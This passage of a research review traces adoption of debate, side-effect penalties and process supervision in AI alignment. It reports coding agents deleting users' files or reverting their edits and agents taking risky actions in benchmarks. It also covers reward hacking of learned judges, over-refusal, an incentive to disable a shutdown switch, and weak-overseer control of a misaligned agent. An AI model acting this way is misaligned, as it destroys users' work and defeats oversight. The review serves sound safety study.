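| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and co-workers; UK AISI | No |
| 2026 | At least eight, including Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues | Yes |

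By this rule, debate was never dormant, but started slowly and then grew. The years from 2019 to 2021 look quiet enough to qualify, but the rule also requires an active start of five papers, and 2018 has only one. A fuller search would probably find more papers, but it would change this result only if it found four more from 2018 and almost none from the next three years. No later period qualifies, because every year from 2022 on has at least two papers.

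Debate probably looks like a technique that came back because training started so long after the proposal. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models in 2018, but nobody in this record trained a language model to debate until 2023, so that part of the proposal had been untried rather than abandoned. The models of 2018 could not hold a debate in ordinary language, which affects the date from which adoption lag should be measured.

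Debate was never dormant, so strictly it cannot have revived, but the three levels of revival still describe how far it has come. It has clearly reached the level of new research. The Google DeepMind run arguably reaches the second level, training a near-frontier model, since a frontier developer trained all the parameters of a capable model. But "near-frontier" is generous, because the model was smaller and from an older generation than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Elasky and colleagues were already testing in May 2026, three months before Google DeepMind published its results.

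Debate has not reached frontier deployment. No developer appears to have documented using it to train or run a released model, and Kenton and colleagues describe their results as "an encouraging early step". Debate's adoption lag is right-censored at 8.4 years as of October 2026, no matter how an analyst scores the training runs.

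## Avoiding side effects: from gridworld penalties to coding agents

A side effect is an unwanted, unnecessary change that an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task. The record for avoiding side effects is harder to interpret than the one for debate. Since November 2025, OpenAI has trained released models to avoid one kind of side effect, but its method does not much resemble the penalties researchers proposed between 2018 and 2020.

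### The problem in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed avoiding negative side effects among five research problems. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, knocking over the vase doesn't reduce the reward, and going around it takes longer. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in a real room that the robot should leave alone.

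Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version compares the room now with how it was at the start. This gives the robot a reason to prevent every change, including changes that people make or that would have happened anyway. They therefore considered comparing the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested learning a penalty for side effects by training on many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so what one learns about side effects might carry over to the other. Most later research pursued penalties that a designer writes in advance.

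### Relative reachability

Researchers tested early ideas in gridworlds, simulated grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In a 2017 gridworld by Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a longer route leaves it where it can be moved back. Standard reinforcement learning agents took the short route, because their reward depended only on reaching the goal quickly.

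Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging the agent for the options it destroys. Let R(x, y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once). If s is the present state, b is the baseline to compare it with, and |S| is the number of possible states, the penalty is

d(s, b) = (1 / |S|) × sum over all states y of max(0, R(b, y) − R(s, y)).

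Suppose the agent can stand in two places, the vase is either whole or broken, and travel time doesn't matter. That makes four states. An agent that has done nothing can still reach all four, but one that has broken the vase can reach only the two with a broken vase, so its penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. An agent that has only crossed the room gets no penalty, because it can walk back.

A cruder penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. That fails when the task requires something irreversible. A robot that breaks eggs for an omelette can no longer return to the baseline, so smashing the plates as well would not increase its penalty. Under relative reachability, the penalty increases with each breakage because each one puts more states out of reach.

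The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with conveyor belt gridworlds. In one, a belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent has an unrelated task. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would count as an irreversible change.

In another gridworld, a belt carries a vase towards its destruction, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match the baseline, a behaviour called offsetting.

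A stepwise baseline avoids both problems. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from the current situation. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting the vase back no longer reduces the penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task. The agent doesn't pursue them, but it pays for any action that changes how well it could. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate the method in three lines:

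penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, a₀)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here a₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. R is the reward for the actual task. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

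Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals. Doing nothing earns no task reward and leaves the goals worth 10 and 8, which add up to a scale of 18. A shortcut through the room would leave them worth 4 and 8, and a detour would leave them worth 10 and 7.

| Action | Task reward | Auxiliary values | Penalty | Penalty divided by 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 and 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 5 | 4 and 8 | 6 | 0.333 |
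| Detour | 4 | 10 and 7 | 1 | 0.056 |

The detour wins when

4 − λ/18 > 5 − 6λ/18, which means λ > 3.6.

At a penalty weight of λ = 3.6, both routes score 3.8. At λ = 9, the detour scores 3.5 and the other route scores 2. Above λ = 72, even the detour scores below zero, so the agent does nothing. The designer has to find a weight between 3.6 and 72 without knowing those limits, because in practice nobody has a table of these scores.

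Dividing by the scale makes the units irrelevant. If the designer doubled every auxiliary reward, the penalty and the scale would both double and the agent would behave as before. This particular scale requires auxiliary rewards to be positive.

Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses. An action that raised the first auxiliary value from 10 to 16 would incur the same penalty as the shortcut. Relative reachability penalizes only losses. If people are about to switch the agent off, it doesn't discourage the agent from disabling the switch, because doing so keeps the agent's options open. Attainable utility preservation penalizes disabling the switch because the agent can then achieve far more than if it does nothing.

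Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random and still got cautious agents that completed their tasks in small gridworlds. The reasoning is that an action that breaks things tends to make many goals easier or harder to achieve, probably including whatever the designer forgot to write into the reward, so the designer doesn't have to know what was left out.

The next test was SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in 2019. It builds large random levels from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns and can destroy other patterns as it moves. SafeLife measures side effects by comparing the level with how it would have developed without the agent.

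In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested agents in SafeLife using a single random auxiliary goal, which they derived from a compressed version of the agent's view. The agent still completed its task with modest overhead and avoided many side effects. That one goal was apparently enough to protect patterns that nobody had told the agent to protect. But SafeLife is a grid-based game, and its agents chose from a handful of moves.

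### Known flaws and a thinning literature

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans reviewed these methods in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). They organised the difficulties around the baseline, the measure of deviation and the weight of the penalty.

Doing nothing can be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if it doesn't steer, but a penalty for departing from inaction would penalize steering. The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for useful offsetting as well as harmful offsetting. If a robot opens the front door and the wind is about to knock over a vase, the robot should close the door. But once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so the robot gains nothing by closing it. A designer can extend the comparison further into the future so that it penalizes the robot for opening the door, but this requires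 an accurate prediction of the wind.

The main obstacle to using the penalty outside games was the amount of computation it required. Each Q_i is the solution to a separate reinforcement learning problem, so adding ten auxiliary goals means solving, or at least approximating, ten more problems. A computer can do this exactly for a small gridworld, but for an agent that edits files and sends messages, it isn't even obvious how to write the goals down. Overman and Bayati add that the method provides no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and no guarantee about how often the agent will still do harm.

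Papers on such penalties seem to have thinned out after 2021. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues published a version based on possible future tasks, and in 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues showed that an agent could learn which actions are irreversible from the order in which it sees events. Klassen and colleagues, and separately Alamdari and colleagues, were still working on side effects in planning and reinforcement learning in 2022. In 2026, Overman and Bayati briefly surveyed side-effect avoidance and cited nothing newer than 2021. A short survey can leave out papers, but this gap would be odd if the field were busy.

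This may or may not count as dormancy under the example rule. If relative reachability marks the start, the rule requires five papers in a single year between 2018 and 2020, and only two of the works named here come from the busiest of those years. A fuller search could well find the rest. The quiet years from 2023 to 2025 fit the rule much better than anything in the history of debate. But only work on the penalties was quiet then, since other researchers had begun testing language models for the same behaviour.

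### Tests of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, such as a file system or a bank account, and lets it choose how to use them. In September 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, a test in which a second language model simulates the tools. The agent gets responses as if it were transferring money or deleting files, but nothing real happens. The test has 144 cases, and in many of them the instructions leave out a detail the agent should ask about. Another model judges whether the agent took a risky action.

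Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases by this automatic judgement. Human reviewers considered 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found realistic, so the true rate is uncertain. With ToolEmu, researchers no longer needed a formula for impact, because a language model could review the agent's actions and flag problems such as a deleted folder.

Many benchmarks followed. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) uses an Android emulator, so the apps work and a program can inspect the phone afterwards. Of its 250 tasks, 100 carry little risk, 100 carry serious risk, and 50 contain malicious instructions planted for the agent to find. Some tasks come in pairs. In one pair, the agent has to share a photo by Bluetooth, and the photo is harmless in one version but shows credit card details in the other. A good agent completes the harmless task, and refuses or asks for consent in the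 risky one.

This design catches agents that are safe only because they do little, whereas a test with only risky tasks would give its best score to an agent that never does anything. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, refused many of the risky tasks but completed the fewest harmless ones. GPT-4o completed most of the harmless tasks but often went ahead with the risky ones too. GPT-5 had the best balance. The weight λ in the old penalty sets the same trade-off between avoiding harm and completing tasks.

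*BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) extended such tests to 1,312 tasks on websites, phones and simulated robots, without malicious users or planted instructions. The best of 13 agents completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. In the worst case, an agent completed the task but did something unsafe along the way in 41% of attempts. These rates don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite ordinary tasks so that each contained a risk.

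Other work suggests that a small share of an agent's actions accounts for most of the danger. *SABER* (2025) analysed agents that handle requests from airline and shop customers. Actions that changed something, such as cancelling a booking, made up 14% to 18% of the steps. On the shop tasks, each extra or missing action of this kind cut the odds of success by 87% to 96%, depending on the model. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, a 96% cut in the odds leaves a success rate of about 14%. Extra searches and look-ups made much less difference.

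This result is partly due to the benchmark grading an agent largely by the final contents of a database. An unnecessary change to the database almost guarantees a failure, while an unnecessary search doesn't alter it. The practical suggestion is for agents to ask for confirmation only before they change something, which would interrupt the user in about one turn in six. That suggestion doesn't depend on the exact size of the effect.

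### Training coding models not to undo a user's work

Coding agents made side effects a practical problem for developers. They work in folders that often contain their users' unfinished work, and they can delete that work with a single command. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains that a request as ordinary as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete files permanently.

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's changes. It therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it released as a frontier coding model on 19 November 2025. While the model worked on a task, the simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's own. The model received a reward if it finished the task without reverting the user's edits.

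OpenAI used the same training for the next model, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that, for that model's successor, OpenAI added instructions in the Codex command-line program for the model to raise conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described a harder exercise in which the model has to undo its own changes after a long session and leave a simulated user's work intact. A model that never reverts anything fails, so the model has to keep track of who changed what. OpenAI reports separate scores for this exercise, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) continues both series of scores to April 2026.

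| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own changes perfectly reverted | User's work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The first column shows steady progress but doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The score had already risen by 0.04 between the two models before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it rose by 0.05 when OpenAI introduced the simulated user. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also changed the instructions. General improvements in the models could also explain some of the rise. OpenAI published no comparison between otherwise identical models with and without the simulated user.

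GPT-5.3-Codex's scores also varied widely between tests. It scored 0.88 on avoiding destructive actions but 0.08 on preserving a user's work during a long clean-up. OpenAI does not define the scores precisely, but if they are shares of test cases, GPT-5.5 still damaged the user's work in 43% of the clean-up sessions, which were deliberately difficult. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the rise to 88% on the easier destructive-actions test but pointed out that the remaining 12% means users "can't fully rest easy".

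After these releases, in summer 2026, there were reports of GPT-5.6 Sol deleting files, and OpenAI again included a separate section on accidental data-destructive actions in the GPT-5.6 system card. Anthropic also measures reckless and destructive actions by its models. The individual reports show that the training had not solved the problem, but they can't show how often deletions happen or whether they became rarer.

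OpenAI also limits side effects in ways other than this training. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and lets the agent edit files only in the current project. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer but not the project, which is where the user's unfinished work usually is. OpenAI trains models that operate a computer directly to ask for confirmation before risky steps. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on asking for confirmation before financial transactions and 0.98 before high-stakes messages.

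### Whether the deployed method descends from the penalties

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card lists seven references, which cover jailbreaks, the ranking of conflicting instructions, and tests of biological, security and engineering skills. None concerns side effects. In the cards for the next four models in the table, the passages on destructive actions cite no research. Developers often leave the origins of a method out of such documents, so the missing citations would mean little by themselves. But OpenAI did credit a published framework for another part of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's safety training, which teaches the model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

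OpenAI said it introduced the training because of a failure it had seen in its own products, which is enough to explain the method without any older research. The company certainly knew of the problem as researchers had posed it, because John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, worked there in 2016. But this doesn't show that the training came from the penalties, which other groups introduced two years later.

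The methods also work differently. An agent with an impact penalty compares the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, and nobody has to specify which changes are bad. OpenAI chose one bad change, created training situations that encouraged it, and rewarded the model for avoiding it. This is close to subtracting reward for broken vases, an approach that Amodei and colleagues thought could not cover every side effect. OpenAI's method is closer to their suggestion of learning about side effects across many tasks, if what the model learns about a user's edits carries over to, say, a customer database.

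Some evidence on whether such lessons carry over comes from much smaller models. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each tool is labelled as only computing, only reading, making a correctable change, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients will have read it. The rules require the agent to propose an irreversible action and wait for the user's approval. Before training, the open model Qwen3-4B deleted or sent something without approval 94 times on the main test.

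Kovalenko and Redchych then trained the model on examples of good conduct. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. The habit of asking first transferred less well. It depended on the names of particular tools, and the model lost much of it when those names changed. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. A frontier model may generalise better than one with four billion parameters, but OpenAI's scores don't show whether it does, because they measure almost the same behaviour that OpenAI trained.

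Unlike OpenAI, the researchers who build benchmarks refer to the older work. Lee and colleagues take their notion of negative side effects from the 2016 paper, and Kovalenko and Redchych cite relative reachability. Both teams take up the problem from the older work, but neither uses a reachability or attainable-utility penalty.

### The old penalty in a new role

Overman and Bayati brought back the penalty itself in May 2026. They replaced the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score, including small language models. If q_i(s, a) is overseer i's score for action a, the new penalty is

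Δ(s, a) = sum over i of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

and the agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating. The form is that of attainable utility preservation without the scale. The change removes the most expensive part of the old method, because asking a small model for a score is far cheaper than solving a reinforcement learning problem for each auxiliary goal.

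They also let the weight adjust itself. The user chooses a target rate of violations, α. After each step, the system observes the loss ℓ, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and up to 1 otherwise, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α).

With η = 0.1 and a target of 5%, a full violation raises the weight λ by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore raises λ as much as 19 clean steps lower it, and the weight settles where violations occur about once in 20 steps. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

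The proof assumes that a baseline action never does harm. For every other action, at least one overseer must give a score different from the baseline's, because a penalty of zero stays zero at any weight. The guarantee is also loose at first. If a weight of 0.9 is enough to force the baseline action everywhere and λ starts at zero, then after 100 steps with the settings above, the theorem still permits a violation rate of 0.05 + (0.9/0.1 + 1)/100 = 15%, three times the target.

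Their main test of behavior over a long series of decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each oversaw one area, such as honesty or harm. Results for *Hero of Kendrickstone* are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

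| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty. Violations fell by about two-fifths, from 21.5% to 12.7%, though Overman and Bayati describe this as halving them. The agent earned somewhat less under the stricter targets, and at 5% it earned little more than one that always played safe. Violations also stayed close to the targets in a separate test on software tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent.

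The old difficulty of choosing a baseline came back too. These games have no do-nothing action, so Overman and Bayati used the action with the fewest violations as the baseline. Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, both to choose that baseline and to calculate the loss. The reported rates therefore cover only the violations that Sonnet 4.5 recognised in excess of the baseline's. In real use, someone would have to judge the violations after each step. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, and even one deleted database may be a catastrophe for its owner.

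Their system uses the old mechanism for a broader purpose, letting weak overseers restrain a stronger agent. Lying to a character in a game is misconduct, but it isn't a side effect in the 2016 sense. OpenAI's training, by contrast, serves the original aim without the old mechanism. Under broad coding, that training would count as deployment in November 2025. Under narrow coding, the record would stay open because the penalty has returned only in new research.

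## Process supervision: a technique that returned in several forms

Process supervision gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, whereas outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried step-by-step rewards and given them up. Ten months later it described a model it had trained to write proofs by rewarding sound arguments. DeepSeek had changed the method in the meantime, and other researchers had never stopped working on the original, so this may not count as a quick revival.

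### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

A model can reach a right answer through a wrong step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave an example from one of their own models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day.

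| Model's solution | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | Correct | Correct |
| "there are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | Correct | Wrong |
| Final answer: 12 | Correct | Wrong |

The labels follow the rules the researchers used in training. Outcome supervision gives every step the label of the final answer, so it would reward the nonsense about days. In process supervision, a person marks the first major mistake, and that step and all later ones count as wrong.

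A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict the step labels, so that people don't have to read every solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes one way to turn its predictions into a score. If p₁ is the estimated chance that step 1 is free of errors, and so on up to the last step T, then

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, and thirty give 0.55. A developer can use these scores to pick the best of many finished solutions without changing the model that wrote them, or as rewards to train that model with reinforcement learning.

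One reason to reward individual steps is credit assignment, or working out which parts of an attempt deserve reward or blame. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the answer. About 36% of attempts will succeed. An outcome reward penalizes every step in the other 64%, although a failed attempt contains fewer than two wrong steps on average. Step rewards identify the mistakes, so the model can learn faster.

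The other reason is safety. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction. It could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when the assistant takes it, a later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. Training then gives the assistant no incentive to manipulate users in this way, even if nobody would have noticed.

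A method can serve the first purpose without serving the second. Human labels are expensive, so many researchers generate step labels automatically, as *PRO-Step* (2026) describes. A model continues from a step several times, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75. This helps with credit assignment, but the score depends entirely on outcomes. Most continuations from the absurd step in the face mask solution would probably reach 12, so that step would score close to 1.

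### The case for the method in 2022 and 2023

Ought, a research group that had been studying how AI could review scientific literature, made the general case for process supervision in *The spectrum* (April 2022). Ought pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and its parts, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes succeed. It wanted AI systems built the same way, from short subtasks that people can understand and check.

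Ought argued that process supervision would let AI help with tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts over decades. It also argued that without training on outcomes, a system would not be rewarded for gaming how they are measured. But Ought conceded that training on outcomes had usually prevailed in machine learning. In vision and language processing, researchers had started with structured systems but replaced them with models trained end to end because those worked much better.

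The idea is older than Ought's essay. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the writer Holden Karnofsky also promoted it and credited it mainly to Paul Christiano. Christiano also helped introduce debate and learning from human preferences.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough experiment in November 2022. They used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and a language model with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote 96 solutions for each test problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or using a reward model. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a right answer in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

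| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
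| Imitation, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding a model for correct final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training it to imitate worked solutions, and required much less human input, but the reasoning contained more mistakes. Using a process reward model instead of an outcome reward model made little difference, reducing trace error (the rate of mistakes in the reasoning) from 4.4% to 3.5%. The 3.5% figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to see a mistake.

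The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that checking steps was easier for the model than working out the final answer. They warned that the same might not happen outside mathematics. Bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, but a manipulative assistant may well get better ratings for being manipulative.

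In May 2023, Lightman and co-workers at OpenAI reported a clearer advantage for step labels. They used a much harder problem set, MATH, than Uesato and colleagues had, and collected about 80 times as many step labels (800,000). Their process reward model (PRM) picked correct solutions to 78% of a representative sample of test problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), reports that the PRM's lead over an outcome reward model grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased.

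An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method, and it discourages adoption. OpenAI wrote that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain", because the safer method also performed better. If that held elsewhere, competition between developers would speed up adoption instead of slowing it.

The experiment supports less than that because it left out two things that matter to a company that wants to train a reasoning model. It compared reward models by having them choose among finished solutions, so it didn't show what a model learns from thousands of rounds of training against step scores. It also didn't count the cost of 800,000 human judgements as part of the alignment tax.

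### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempt

DeepSeek tried step rewards in large-scale training while developing its reasoning model R1, but settled on a much simpler system for mathematics, code and logic, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model earned one reward when a program confirmed that its final answer was correct or its code passed tests, and another when it marked off its reasoning in the required format. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. With these rewards alone, a preliminary model called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of problems in the 2024 AIME mathematics competition to 77.9%.

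DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gave its reasons:

- Outside tidy mathematical solutions, it is hard to define what a single step is.
- It is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is right. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes computing power and complicates the training.

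DeepSeek found that process reward models (PRMs) were good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but that these benefits were small compared with the extra computation they required in large-scale reinforcement learning. This fits OpenAI's result better than it appears to, since OpenAI tested only the ranking of finished solutions. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failure didn't show the approach couldn't work.

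The published evidence is thin, because DeepSeek gave no scores for the failed attempts. Its complaint about reward hacking also applies beyond step rewards. DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including those that judge only outcomes, and researchers who trained debaters had the same problem with their model judges. R1 did show that credit assignment mattered less than people had thought. Where a program can check the answer, a large model can learn to reason well without anyone telling it which steps were wrong. This result has little bearing on the safety reason for process supervision, which concerns tasks where nobody can check the outcome reliably.

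Secondary sources can get even this prominent case wrong. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), published two months after R1, states that R1 used a reward model trained on human labels of individual steps, but DeepSeek reported that it did not. An analyst who relied on the survey would wrongly record a frontier deployment of process supervision in January 2025, 2.2 years after the experiment by Uesato and colleagues.

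### Judging steps without step labels

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, asked whether a dedicated PRM was worth training at all. They used ProcessBench, a test in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, combines a model's accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with its accuracy on correct ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

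On the GSM8K part of the test, one small mathematics model marked every correct solution as correct but caught only 15.5% of the flawed ones, so it scored 26.8.

The reasoning models R1 and QwQ-32B averaged 83.5 and 83.7 over the whole test. The best dedicated PRM, with 72 billion parameters, reached 78.3, and the others scored between 26.6 and 73.5. Feng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on answers teaches a model to judge steps as a by-product.

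The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training. The reasoning models could write out an analysis before giving a verdict, while the dedicated PRMs assigned scores directly. DeepSeek also trained R1 on example solutions and, late in training, on rewards for helpfulness and safety, so R1 did not learn from answers alone. A smaller experiment by Feng and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it during training. Its ability to judge steps improved together with its accuracy, and on the easier problems it improved sharply within the first 80 training steps.

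PRMs were also of little use to models this strong. When R1 or QwQ-32B wrote many solutions to a problem, picking one with a PRM often worked less well than taking the most common answer. Letting a model score its own solutions worked better, but on difficult problems sometimes fewer than 10% of the solutions it approved were correct. So although the models had learned to find other people's mistakes, they still couldn't reliably judge their own work.

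### Reward models that explain their scores, and rewards for agents

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that a 2024 study found existing process reward models (PRMs) did poorly on harder mathematics and did worse than ordinary language models that were simply told to criticise each step. One response to this weakness was GenPRM, introduced by Zhao and co-workers in 2025, which writes out its reasons before labelling a step right or wrong. The model in training can also use these reasons to learn what the error was.

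Other researchers took PRMs beyond mathematics. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applied them to doctors' notes, where an error may be an invented symptom or a missing scan. *VersaPRM* (2025), which appeared within weeks of DeepSeek's report, covers several fields. It labels a step "good" if it is correct, easy to verify, appropriate at that point and useful, but only "acceptable" if it is correct but redundant. In September 2026, *PRO-Step* trained a PRM for systems that look up documents as they reason. The PRM explains its scores and checks both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved passages support it. In October, *BioPRM* (2026) introduced a verifier for the steps of biological laboratory protocols.

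Process supervision is harder for agents because a search or a click is often neither right nor wrong in itself. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains, researchers who extended PRMs to agents had to estimate an action's value from what eventually happened. This undermines the safety argument, which depends on judging steps independently of outcomes. The paper replaces the learned judge with program checks on each step, such as checking that a step meant to return a date does return one. These checks need no labels, and persuasive wording can't get the wrong type of output past them, but they can still pass an incorrect date.

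Process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score reasoning steps, can still be exploited. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on PRM scores can pick up on quirks of the PRM and score better without reasoning better, an objection DeepSeek had raised sixteen months earlier.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the verification of whole proofs

DeepSeek itself returned to judging reasoning in November 2025. Rewarding final answers doesn't work for training a model to prove theorems, because a proof has no final number to check. Models trained with such rewards also often wrote invalid proofs and called them correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the company instead trained a verifier that reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal error.

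Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs in this way, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But the verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while citing problems that didn't exist. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems were real. On a validation set, the average quality of the verifier's reviews, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

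The model that writes the proofs also has to review them. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the model gives itself, and m the quality of its self-review from 0 to 1. For a response in the right format, the reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

A model that writes a hopeless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it reports the flaws in a perfect self-review (m = 1), and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A rigorous proof with a perfect self-review gets 1, so the model gets some reward for reporting a mistake but much more for fixing it.

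As the model improved, its proofs became harder to check, so DeepSeek kept retraining the verifier. In the last two rounds, repeated automatic checks replaced all human labelling. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier. The model used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 reviews of each proof, and it could revise the proofs over up to 16 rounds.

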